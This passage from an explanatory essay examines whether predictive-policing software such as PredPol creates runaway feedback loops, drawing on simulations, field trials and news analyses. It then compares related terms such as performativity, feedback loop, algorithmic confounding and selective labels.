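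This was a simulation of what the software would have recommended, and no officer followed its maps. The result by race also involved no feedback, because the simulated patrols didn't change the records. The algorithm reproduced an imbalance that earlier policing had created in the records.

Lum and Isaac added feedback in a second simulation. Whenever the algorithm marked a square, they increased the number of crimes recorded there that day by 20% and used the new total in later predictions. The gap between the predicted rates for marked and unmarked squares widened. But because each increase was 20% of that day's real records, the total for a square could never exceed its real total by more than 20%. The simulation shows how patrols could distort predictions, but it doesn't show that the distortion would grow without limit.

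Critics objected that people don't always use drugs where they live, and that PredPol doesn't predict drug crime. HRDAG, the research group that published Lum's replies, answers in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, and that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social events. It defends the choice of drug crime on the grounds that the health survey provides an independent comparison, which is rarely available for other crimes. That is a good reason to use drug crime to show that police records can be unrepresentative, but it doesn't show that burglary records are equally distorted.

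### Two areas in an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, study the feedback mathematically. Imagine an urn in which each red ball stands for a recorded crime in area A and each black ball for one in area B. One officer patrols one of the areas each day:

1. The officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and goes to the area it represents. An area with 60% of the records therefore has a 60% chance of a patrol.
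2. The officer finds a crime there with probability $\lambda_A$ in area A or $\lambda_B$ in area B.
3. If the officer finds one, a ball of the same colour goes into the urn. Nothing goes in for the other area, whatever happened there.

Suppose the areas have equal crime rates but A starts with 60 records and B with 40. The next new record has a 60% chance of coming from A, which would leave A with 61 of 101 records, and a 40% chance of coming from B, which would leave it with 60 of 101. A's expected share is

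$$\frac{0.6 \times 61 + 0.4 \times 60}{101} = 0.60.$$

The same calculation applies at every later step, so A's expected share stays at 60%. In any one run, its share settles at a random value drawn from a Beta(60, 40) distribution, usually between 50% and 70%. If each area starts with only one record, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The feedback doesn't push A's share steadily upward in this case, but it also doesn't correct an imbalance that came from earlier policing or luck.

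Now suppose that officers find a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If $y$ is B's share of the records, the probability that the next new record comes from B is

$$\frac{0.11y}{0.10(1-y) + 0.11y}.$$

When the shares are equal, this probability is 52.4%, B's true share of crime. If B's share of the records rises to 52.4%, the probability rises to 54.8%. Because the probability is always above B's current share, that share keeps drifting upwards. Ensign and colleagues prove that it eventually approaches 100%, which leaves the other area with almost no patrols even though the two crime rates differ by only one percentage point.

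How long this takes depends heavily on how long records stay in use, and the proof doesn't give a time. Suppose each area starts with 100 records, one patrol goes out each day, and the police never discard a record. Ignoring chance fluctuations, B would take nearly 8,000 years to reach two-thirds of the records, or about 80 years with 100 patrols a day. If each year's patrols instead depend only on the previous year's records, the ratio of B's records to A's grows by 10% a year, so B reaches two-thirds after about 7 years and 90% after 23. With monthly updates that use only the previous month's records, B would reach those shares after about 7 and 23 months.

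Patrols concentrate in one area faster when crime rates differ more between areas. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland areas with the most drug records, using estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug-use incidents a day and giving each record a 1% chance of expiring daily. In proportion to its estimated drug use, the first area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but its share approached 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

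Runaway feedback concentrates patrols in the area where officers find crime most often, which may not be the area that had more records at the start. If officers are equally likely to notice crime in both areas, the feedback exaggerates a real difference in crime. If they search harder in one area, the model can keep sending more patrols there even if it has less crime.

The urn model divides patrols in proportion to recorded crime, whereas the maps PredPol gives officers mark the highest-ranked squares. A small difference between two squares can affect patrols more under a ranking, because it is enough to put one square on the map and leave the other off.

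### Discounting what patrols find

Ensign and colleagues correct the urn by drawing a second ball whenever the officer finds a crime and adding the new record only if the two balls differ in colour. A crime in B then enters the records with probability $y\lambda_B(1-y)$, and one in A with probability $(1-y)\lambda_A y$. Both probabilities contain the factor $y(1-y)$, so the ratio of new records from B to those from A is $\lambda_B$ to $\lambda_A$, whatever the current split of patrols. In the example, B's share settles at the correct 52.4%.

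Suppose officers visit area A on 90% of 1,000 days and area B on the rest, and find a crime on 10% of visits to either area. They find about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The correction discards 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B, which leaves about 9 from each. This method works on the same principle as inverse weighting, but discards records instead of reweighting them.

The correction changes only the input to the prediction software. Ensign and colleagues tested it on PredPol's algorithm with 300 simulated years of patrols in Oakland. The predicted split between areas varied wildly from one run to another without the correction, but with it the predictions were centred on the right split, though still noisy.

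A police department would have to choose patrols partly at random to use this method. The correction discards everything officers find in a square that is certain to get a patrol because it is in the top 20, and it can't recover any crimes from a square that is never patrolled. The correction estimates the rate at which officers find crime, so it can't correct for officers who search harder in one area.

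### When residents report crimes

Residents' reports can reach the police from areas without a patrol, and they greatly weaken the runaway effect. Let $w$ be the weight that the model gives to discovered crimes and $1-w$ the weight it gives to reported ones. If both types of record reflect the true crime rates, B's share of the records settles where

$$y = \frac{\lambda_B(1-w+wy)}{\lambda_A(1-wy) + \lambda_B(1-w+wy)}.$$

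With $w=1$, the model is the original urn, and B ends up with all the patrols. With $w=0$, B's share of patrols matches its share of crime. With equal weights and crime rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, B's share settles at 53.6%, slightly above the correct 52.4%. If B's rate is 20% instead, its share settles at 73% rather than the correct 67%.

Ensign and colleagues correctly emphasise that reported crimes reduce the distortion but don't remove it. Still, a permanent error of one or six percentage points is very different from an area losing all its patrols. They remove the remaining error by discounting discovered crimes but not reported ones.

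Their calculation assumes that residents report crimes at the same rate everywhere. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, examine what happens when reporting rates differ. They simulated crime in Bogotá using a survey of about 10,000 people, who said whether they had been victims of crime and whether they had told the police. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on only the reported crimes. Its predicted hot spots moved away from some areas with high crime but little reporting, towards areas with high or medium crime and more reporting.

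For example, an area with 100 burglaries and a reporting rate of 20% produces 20 records, while one with 60 burglaries and a reporting rate of 50% produces 30. More patrols go to the second area based on the model's predictions, even though it has fewer burglaries. The records would be just as misleading if nobody acted on the predictions, so this error doesn't depend on a feedback loop. A loop would require the extra patrols to change how often people report crimes, for instance by changing how much they trust the police.

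The direction of the bias isn't obvious in advance. Akpinar and colleagues cite American research in which 44% of assaults with a Black victim and a Black offender were reported, compared with 25 to 33% for other racial combinations. Recorded crime also depends on whether the police record the complaints they receive. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* gives the example of Kensington, where police were more likely to accept complaints from middle-class residents than from white working-class ones.

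A newer method flags suspicious records without estimating the missing crimes. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's reporting pattern with those of similar areas. An unusual pattern may be worth investigating, but it doesn't show how much crime went unreported, or why.

### Patrols that prevent crime

The urn model leaves out the main purpose of patrols, which is to prevent crime. If a patrol deters a burglar, there is no burglary to report, and the predicted rate for that square falls. This balancing feedback makes the prediction partly self-defeating.

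Suppose two areas, A and B, would each have 100 reported burglaries a month without patrols, and that sending every patrol to one area would prevent 20 there. If A starts with 60% of the patrols, it has 88 reported burglaries and B has 92. Allocating the next month's patrols in proportion to these reports gives A 49%, and the split soon settles at half each.

Patrols can also discover crimes that nobody would have reported. Suppose sending every patrol to one area would uncover 30 such crimes and prevent 20 burglaries. More patrols now mean more recorded crime, so the feedback is reinforcing. But with 60% of patrols, A has only 106 records to B's 104, so its share of patrols falls to 50.5% the next month. The feedback doesn't run away because most records still come from residents' reports.

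Mohler and colleagues tested forecasting software on real patrols in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, the software and a human crime analyst separately marked squares on a map as likely places for burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars. Officers used one of the two maps, chosen at random, and the maps looked the same apart from the positions of the squares. The trial covered 510 days across the three divisions.

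On days with the software's maps, each extra 1,000 minutes of patrol in the marked squares was associated with about one fewer crime in the division. At average patrol levels, this implies 7.4% less crime than with no patrols in those squares. The estimated reduction with the analysts' maps was about half as large and not statistically significant. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler later acknowledged in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018) that the data are too imprecise to conclude that the software reduced crime more than the analysts did. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of programme ratings, nevertheless presents the 7.4% as a reduction relative to the analysts' maps.

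The map was chosen at random, but patrol time depended on how busy officers were with other calls. On a day with a lot of crime, they would have had less time to patrol the squares, which could make patrols appear to prevent crime even if they had no effect.

Another comparison avoids this problem but is less precise. In one division, 4.7% of crimes fell inside the software's squares on days when officers didn't have its map, and 3.9% did on days when they had it. Deterrence would cause such a drop, but the percentages represent only 46 and 38 crimes, so chance could easily explain the difference. Mohler and Brantingham co-founded PredPol, so independent evidence is particularly useful.

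*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) uses data from a large American police force. In November 2019, the force added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes that PredPol used for its maps. The software kept calculating the old set of squares in the background, but officers no longer saw them. Jabri could therefore compare squares that officers had been told to patrol with similar ones that the software had selected but not shown them.

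Showing squares to officers reduced serious property and violent crime by about three incidents per 1,000 squares, with no sign that the crime had moved to neighbouring squares. There was weaker evidence that recorded traffic incidents increased, presumably because officers noticed more of them. The force based its maps on crimes such as robbery and car theft, for which the feedback was balancing, since patrols reduced the crime that fed later predictions. If the force had also used traffic offences, patrols might have raised the predictions for the places they visited. Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback depends on which crimes go into the predictions.

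Trials elsewhere have had mixed results. Akpinar and colleagues report that a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence that crime fell. In Pittsburgh, serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones. Officers there made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols, so those arrests could hardly have driven a runaway feedback loop.

### Arrests by race

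Patrols can affect people unequally even if the arrests they make never enter the model. Brantingham and colleagues compared arrests in the Los Angeles trial on days when patrols used the software's maps with arrests on days when they used the analysts' maps. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested didn't differ significantly, and total arrests in each division were similar.

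Inside the marked squares, however, the software's maps led to roughly twice as many arrests as the analysts' maps. The counts were 61 versus 33 in one division, 57 versus 34 in another (after an adjustment for the number of days), and 208 versus 102 in the third. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the higher crime rate in the squares the software chose, since arrests per recorded crime were no higher there than in the analysts' squares.

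If a department had trained its model on these arrests, the increase could have strengthened later predictions for the same places. But the Los Angeles model used only reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars. The trial also couldn't have detected a feedback loop that developed slowly. The type of map changed from day to day while the software kept learning from one shared set of records, so there was no separate area or period in which the effects of the software's maps could build up.

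The result by race shows only that the software did about the same as the analysts. If both sent officers disproportionately to Black neighbourhoods, the comparison wouldn't show it. Brantingham and colleagues also had no data on stops and searches that didn't end in arrest.

Jabri compared squares that officers saw with squares they didn't, and found that patrols widened racial gaps in arrests. For serious violent crime, the gap widened because arrests of white people fell. For traffic incidents, there was some evidence that arrests of Black people rose. Sending more patrols to the marked squares can change who gets arrested even if replacing an analyst with software makes little difference.

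### Whether anyone has observed a runaway loop

None of these studies observed a runaway loop in a working police department. To do so, researchers would have to show that predictions changed where officers went, that officers then recorded more crime there, and that those records raised later predictions. They would also have to show that this cycle repeated and that the increases were larger than any change in crime could explain.

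The largest set of real predictions answers only part of this question. The news organisation The Markup (2021) and the technology site Gizmodo analysed 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 American police agencies between 2018 and 2021. The neighbourhoods with the most predictions tended to have more Black, Latino and low-income residents than the rest of each jurisdiction. In 20 of the 38 jurisdictions, most white residents lived in areas with fewer predictions than the median, or none. The same was true of Black residents in only four jurisdictions and of Latino residents in seven.

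This is strong evidence about where the software directed attention, but not about why. Crime, unequal reporting and earlier policing could all produce the same pattern without any feedback from PredPol. In one division during the Los Angeles trial, 62% of the software's squares were the same 30 days later, but this persistence doesn't prove feedback either. The formula's long-term rate would keep many of those squares in place even if patrols had no effect on the records.

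The Markup also compared arrest rates in the predicted areas on days with and without a prediction, and found no difference in the 11 departments that provided enough data. That could mean that patrols didn't lead to arrests, or that officers ignored the predictions. Almost every department refused to provide data that would distinguish between these explanations. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that officials in Plainfield, New Jersey, said they had never used the system to direct patrols. If that is true, the predictions there could not have started a loop, however biased they were.

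Some writers nevertheless describe the loop as an established fact. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that algorithmic policing "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy" in poor and minority neighbourhoods. It supports this by quoting Lum and Isaac on selection bias and confirmation bias, but they were explaining a possible mechanism, which they then simulated. The same article cites Bernard Harcourt's argument that predictive policing can suppress crime in the areas it targets and increase it elsewhere, which would shift later predictions away from the targeted areas.

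Newer simulations haven't resolved this. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) uses crime records from Baltimore and suggests that the direction of bias could reverse over longer periods. But it treats recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened and leaves out the effect of patrols on crime.

A better field test would randomly assign whole areas to different prediction methods for several years, keep their training data separate, and log every patrol. It would also record whether a resident or an officer first identified each crime, which would distinguish feedback from deterrence and reporting. There are now fewer opportunities to run such a test with PredPol. Judging by the dates The Markup compiled, about half of the 38 agencies had stopped using it by early 2021. Los Angeles, where the main trial took place, has ended its contract.

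## Which of the terms can replace one another

Writers can often swap these terms without causing confusion, because a single system can fit several of them. The choice matters only when a case fits one term but not another. A video site's recommender, for example, fits all three. It is performative because it changes what people click on, part of a feedback loop because it learns from those clicks, and a source of algorithmic confounding because its logs can mislead researchers.

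The table compares the terms on four questions. A "no" in the third column means the term doesn't require data to return to a model, though in practice the data may do so.

| Term | Does the outcome change, or only the record? | Must the altered data return to the model? | Towards the prediction or away? | What carries the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy | Outcome | No | Towards | Belief |
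| Self-fulfilling prediction | Outcome | No | Towards | Anything |
| Self-defeating prediction | Outcome | No | Away | Anything |
| Barnesian performativity | Outcome | No | Towards | Use of a theory, with or without belief |
| Counterperformativity | Outcome | No | Away | Use of a theory |
| Looping effect | Outcome: the people classified | Yes, experts revise the classification | Either | People's response to the classification |
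| Reactivity | Outcome, record or both | No | Either | Awareness of being observed or measured |
| Goodhart's law | Outcome, record or both | No | Not specified | Reliance on a statistic for control |
| Campbell's law | Both | No | Not specified | Pressure on the people measured |
| Lucas critique | Outcome | No | Either | Expectations about policy |
| Strategic classification | Only the recorded characteristics | No | The outcome stays the same | Strategic reaction |
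| Performative prediction | Depends on what the distribution map covers | No | Either | Anything |
| Outcome performativity | Outcome | No | Either | The prediction about that person |
| Distribution shift | Either | No | Either | Anything, including outside causes |
| Selective labels | Only the record | No | Not applicable | A decision |
| Algorithmic confounding | Either | No | Either | The design of the recording system |
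| Feedback loop | Either | Yes, or to another part of the system | Either | Anything |
| Model collapse | Only the record | Yes | Not applicable | Model output in later training data |

Two of the terms also have requirements that none of these questions covers. Merton's prophecy has to begin as a false belief, and algorithmic confounding requires someone to misread the data. The same click log can mislead a researcher who wants to know what viewers like, yet be adequate for an accountant who wants to know how many clicks the site got last week. Unlike the existence of a feedback loop, whether a log is confounded therefore depends on what someone wants to learn from it.

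### Performativity and feedback loops

Performativity can occur without a feedback loop. Suppose a pollster publishes only one election forecast, and it changes the result because some voters like to back a winner. The forecast is performative, but no later forecast uses the result, so there is no loop. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* treats deploying a model as a causal intervention, and a single intervention can change an outcome. For Pagan and colleagues, a changed outcome closes a loop only if someone uses that outcome again.

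Most pollsters poll more than one election, and most companies retrain their models, so performativity and feedback usually occur together. This may be why Lee and Zrnic can describe performative prediction as the study of feedback loops without causing confusion. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* uses the terms more precisely, with "performativity" for the change that a deployed model causes in the process that generates the data, and "feedback loop" for the cycle of deployment and learning.

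The distinction matters for preventing harm. A hospital could break the feedback loop by never retraining its model. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' radiotherapy example, this wouldn't help patients with fast-growing tumours, because the hospital already withheld their treatment based on the original model's predictions.

By contrast, a lender that rejects a group and never makes test loans to it has a feedback loop without performativity, at least if "performativity" means a change in the population. The lender's decisions determine which repayments it retrains on, but they don't make anyone in the group more or less likely to repay.

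### Population or record

That qualification is needed because the distribution map $D(\theta)$ can describe either everyone in the population or only the outcomes that somebody recorded.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants in group A, 90% of whom would repay, and 1,000 in group B, 80% of whom would. It approves people whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 70%, but it wrongly puts group B's chance at 60%, so it lends only to group A and records a repayment rate of 90%. If it lowered its cutoff to 60%, it would lend to both groups and record a rate of 85%. With either cutoff, 85% of all applicants would repay if given a loan. The lender's predictions are therefore performative if $D$ describes the recorded outcomes, which change with the lending rule, but not if $D$ describes the whole population of applicants, which stays the same.

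The choice also determines whether the lender's model is performatively stable. The model is stable if we judge it on the lender's records, because they contain no repayments from group B and so no other estimate for that group fits them better than 60%. If we judge it on the whole population, it isn't stable, because an estimate of 80% would fit better.

Authors often don't state whether $D$ describes the population or the record, and some seem to switch between the two. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* calls a prediction problem performative if predicting influences the distribution of individuals and their outcomes, which suggests the population. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner likewise define performativity as a causal influence on the target of prediction. Yet Hardt lists Ensign and colleagues' policing model among the special cases of performative prediction. In that model,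 crime rates are fixed and patrols affect only which crimes the police record, so it is a case of performative prediction only if $D$ describes the record.

In the loan example that Kehrenberg and colleagues give, the two performative effects are that high interest causes defaults and that customers change their finances to get a better score. They treat the difficulty of observing repayments as a practical problem, not a third effect, although their definition of $D(\theta)$ as "the distribution we encounter" after deploying a model sounds like it refers to the recorded data.

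Valdrighi and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by using two symbols, $D(\theta)$ for the whole population and $\tilde{D}(\theta)$ for the people a lender accepts. This lets them say that retraining goes badly wrong in their example with two types of applicant even though the example has no performative effects. Reserving "performative" for changes in the whole population seems best. If $D$ described the record, a model that only decided which old files to keep would count as performative, and the word would no longer imply that a prediction had changed what it was predicting.

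### Algorithmic confounding and feedback loops

Facebook's encouragement to reach 20 friends confounded the data even though no model learned from the data, but an engineer could still call it a loop. The jump in Netflix ratings in 2004 is a clearer example of confounding without a loop. If Netflix caused the jump by rewording the explanations of its ratings, confounding would mislead an analyst who concluded that people had started to enjoy films more, even though the ratings did not influence the wording.

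A loop can also occur without confounding. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) describes two film viewers who both like drama, but one also likes horror and the other also likes science fiction. If a site happens to recommend drama to both, they rate it highly, and the site keeps recommending it. The site wrongly treats their tastes as the same because it has never shown them anything else.

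They propose reweighting the training data using the probability that the site would recommend each film, given the data it had at the time. The site can calculate this probability because it chose which films to recommend. In their simulations, this method improved the recommendations more than earlier corrections did.

Krauth and colleagues call this "breaking" the loop, but ratings still influence recommendations, and the site still retrains on the results. By Pagan and colleagues' definition, the loop is intact, and the method removes only the bias. The same would be true if the site with the baking video used each round's estimates to set the next round's display probabilities. As long as the site chose displays at random, kept every probability above zero, and logged the probabilities, inverse weighting would still recover the video's effect.

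Some definitions don't make this distinction. *T-RECS* (2021), which presents a tool for simulating recommenders and repeats Chaney and colleagues' experiment, describes algorithmic confounding as training a recommender on behaviour that its own earlier recommendations influenced. By that definition, Krauth and colleagues' system would be confounded even if its estimates of people's tastes were exactly right. Chaney and colleagues' original definition wouldn't count that system as confounded, because it applies only when the site doesn't account for its own influence. A sociologist who downloads an old log can also draw wrong conclusions from it, despite not being part of the site's loop.

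### Self-fulfilling prophecies and performativity

A self-fulfilling prediction is performative, but a performative prediction can also defeat itself, as the navigation app's did, or do neither. For example, a school's prediction is performative if it leads parents to buy books that nobody reads, which changes the data the school uses to choose pupils but not how well their children will do.

Merton's version is narrower still. Suppose a candidate is on course to win with 55% of the vote, and a newspaper correctly predicts victory. Some of the opponent's supporters give up and stay at home, and the candidate wins with 60%. The prediction was self-fulfilling in the looser modern sense but not in Merton's, because it was true from the start.

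Ortmann retells the bank run without Merton's condition, but whether the bank was sound beforehand affects what anyone could have done about the run. Publishing the bank's accounts might have stopped the run if the bank was sound, but would have confirmed the rumour if it was already insolvent.

### Barnesian performativity and performative stability

A model can be performatively stable without influencing anything, so stability is not a mathematical version of MacKenzie's Barnesian performativity, although both involve agreement between a model and the world. The weather doesn't respond to forecasts, so a weather service's best-fitting model is still the best fit after the service uses it. The model is therefore performatively stable, but using it hasn't made the weather more like its predictions, which Barnesian performativity would require.

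A stable model needn't be accurate either. Suppose half of a lender's borrowers default 5% of the time and the other half 35%, whatever the lender predicts. If its model must give every borrower the same figure, the best one is 20%. Retraining will return 20% every time, although that is wrong by 15 percentage points for every borrower. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that this separates machine learning from 1950s economics, which assumed that a forecaster could make perfect private predictions.

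Conversely, using a forecast can bring the world closer to the forecast without making the forecast stable. In the election with the bandwagon effect, publishing a forecast of 60% raised the result from 48% to 52%. That brought the vote closer to the forecast, but a pollster who updated the forecast to match the result would publish 52% next time. The two terms differ because "Barnesian" describes how using a model has changed the world, and "stable" describes how well the model fits once it is in use.

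### Two conflicting claims about which term is broader

Salganik's *Bit by Bit* describes a "performative" kind of algorithmic confounding, which suggests that performativity is a subtype of confounding. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call data feedback loops a special case of performativity. Treating "algorithmic confounding" and "feedback loop" as synonyms would therefore make performativity both a subtype of confounding and a broader category that contains it.

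The contradiction disappears when each term is read as its author defines it. Salganik uses "performativity" in the Barnesian sense and "algorithmic confounding" in its broad sense. Friend suggestions that engineers based on the theory of transitivity fit both definitions, while encouraging users to reach 20 friends is only confounding. He doesn't claim that performativity in other settings, such as options trading, is a kind of confounding.

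Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use "performativity" for any influence a model has on data. They use "data feedback loop" for the process in which a model's outputs enter later training data and so influence later models. In Taori and Hashimoto's example of such a loop, a photo-tagging model labels too many women as nurses, and later models train on those labels. This loop isn't performative in Salganik's sense, because the labels don't lead hospitals to hire more women as nurses.

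The photo example also shows that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's claim holds only if the distribution map describes the record. Another of their examples, dynamic benchmarks, shows the same thing. These are test sets to which researchers keep adding cases that current models get wrong, so the test data change in response to the models even if the population they come from doesn't. If the map describes the population instead, data feedback loops and performativity only overlap. A lender that causes defaults and retrains on them has both, while the photo tagger has only a feedback loop.

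### Recent attempts at unification

Ortmann's category of reflexive performativity is useful because it requires the user to specify what a claim refers to. Someone who applies it to the lender has to decide whether the model describes everyone in the refused group or only the people who get loans, which settles whether the claim is about the population or the record. The category isn't limited to people, since Ortmann also cites an argument that the human distinction between tame and wild wolves helped to produce dogs. But it can't replace "feedback loop", because it applies whether or not anything returns to a model.

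Kehrenberg and colleagues show that a distribution map, $D(\theta)$, can represent many problems that other fields study separately. This is a good reason to share mathematical methods but not to merge the vocabulary, because the map doesn't show why the data change. It also doesn't specify whether anyone will retrain the model. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe performative prediction as an iterative process of training and deployment, but $D(\theta)$ covers only a single deployment.

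Fybish and Susnjak go furthest in treating the terms as one subject, but their synthesis has more problems. They list all of Pagan and colleagues' loops as mechanisms of performativity, including the one in which a lender's data contain only approved loans. But they define performative prediction as prediction that influences or causes an outcome, and a missing repayment record doesn't influence or cause one.

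Adversarial feedback loops and strategic classification are not interchangeable, although Pagan and colleagues equate them. Their adversarial loops include cases where the true outcome changes, such as when students become better prepared or incidents increase because inspectors have stopped coming. Strategic classification, as Hardt and colleagues first defined it, leaves the true outcome unchanged. It can also occur without a loop, as when a family reacts to a rule that a school publishes once and never revises.

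*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) argues that a model can cause distribution shift through any of the five feedback loops. On this account a loop is a possible cause of a shift, so the two terms aren't synonyms. The loops also have different properties; for example, an outcome loop has its effect immediately, while a sampling loop, which changes who takes part, has a delayed effect.

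### A remedy that depends on the term

Suppose a lender notices that its data look different after each new model and concludes that the cause is performativity. The usual advice is to keep retraining until the model stops changing. If the real problem is that the lender never approves a certain group, retraining more often won't help.

Valdrighi and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 100,000 applicants per round and 400 rounds of retraining. The applicants' starting credit scores followed the distribution in a real dataset. The simulation had performative effects because later scores responded to the model, and selective labels because the lender saw outcomes only for approved applicants. The stable model was the one the lender would have reached if it had seen everyone's outcomes. Retraining only on approved applicants left the lender further from that model than the researchers'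 own method did. Adding data from earlier rounds, a technique for speeding up retraining under performativity, made almost no difference.

Their method also uses what the lender knows about refused applicants. It estimates a range for each one's chance of repaying, based on similar people the lender has approved, and trains the model to do well even if the true chance is roughly the worst case in that range. By the end, the average range for refused applicants was about 16% to 24%. The resulting model was the closest to the stable one.

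To calculate these ranges, the lender has to know how much the chance of repaying can differ between similar applicants, and it can't learn this from approved applicants alone. Valdrighi and colleagues suggest estimating it by approving a small number of people at random. A lender that had diagnosed the problem as selective labels from the start would probably have begun with random approvals.

The opposite mistake is also possible. A lender that approves everyone but causes defaults by charging high interest has no missing repayment data to collect. It would have to try a lower rate to learn how the rate affects defaults.

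### Which substitutions are safe

These terms are safe to exchange in ordinary use:

- "Self-defeating prediction" and "self-negating prediction".
- "Oedipus effect" and "reflexivity", when they refer to a prediction's influence on the event it predicts.
- "Feedback loop" and "closed-loop system".
- "Reinforcing feedback" and "positive feedback", or "balancing feedback" and "negative feedback", provided that readers won't take "positive" to mean "good".
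- "Retraining" and "repeated risk minimisation", in papers on performative prediction.

Others are safe in one direction only. The term on the left can give way to the one on the right, but not the reverse:

- Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy → self-fulfilling prediction → performativity.
- Barnesian performativity → effective performativity → generic performativity, in MacKenzie's senses.
- Outcome performativity → performative prediction.
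- Strategic classification → performative prediction.
- Performative drift → distribution shift.
- Selective labels → selection bias.
- Data feedback loop → feedback loop. "Performativity" can replace "data feedback loop" only if the distribution map describes the record.

The following pairs are not safe to exchange, even though many systems fit both terms:

- Performativity and feedback loop.
- Algorithmic confounding and feedback loop.
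- Performativity and algorithmic confounding. A pollster who allows for a forecast's effect on voters has influenced the result but isn't confused about it.
- Selective labels and feedback loop (a court's first risk model has only the former).
- Selective labels and performativity, if "performativity" means a change in the population.
- Barnesian performativity and performative stability.
- Performative stability and performative optimality.
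- Self-fulfilling prediction and reinforcing feedback (the election forecast of 48% fits only the latter).
- Goodhart's law and performative prediction (the traffic after the concert fits only the latter).
- Strategic classification and adversarial feedback loop.
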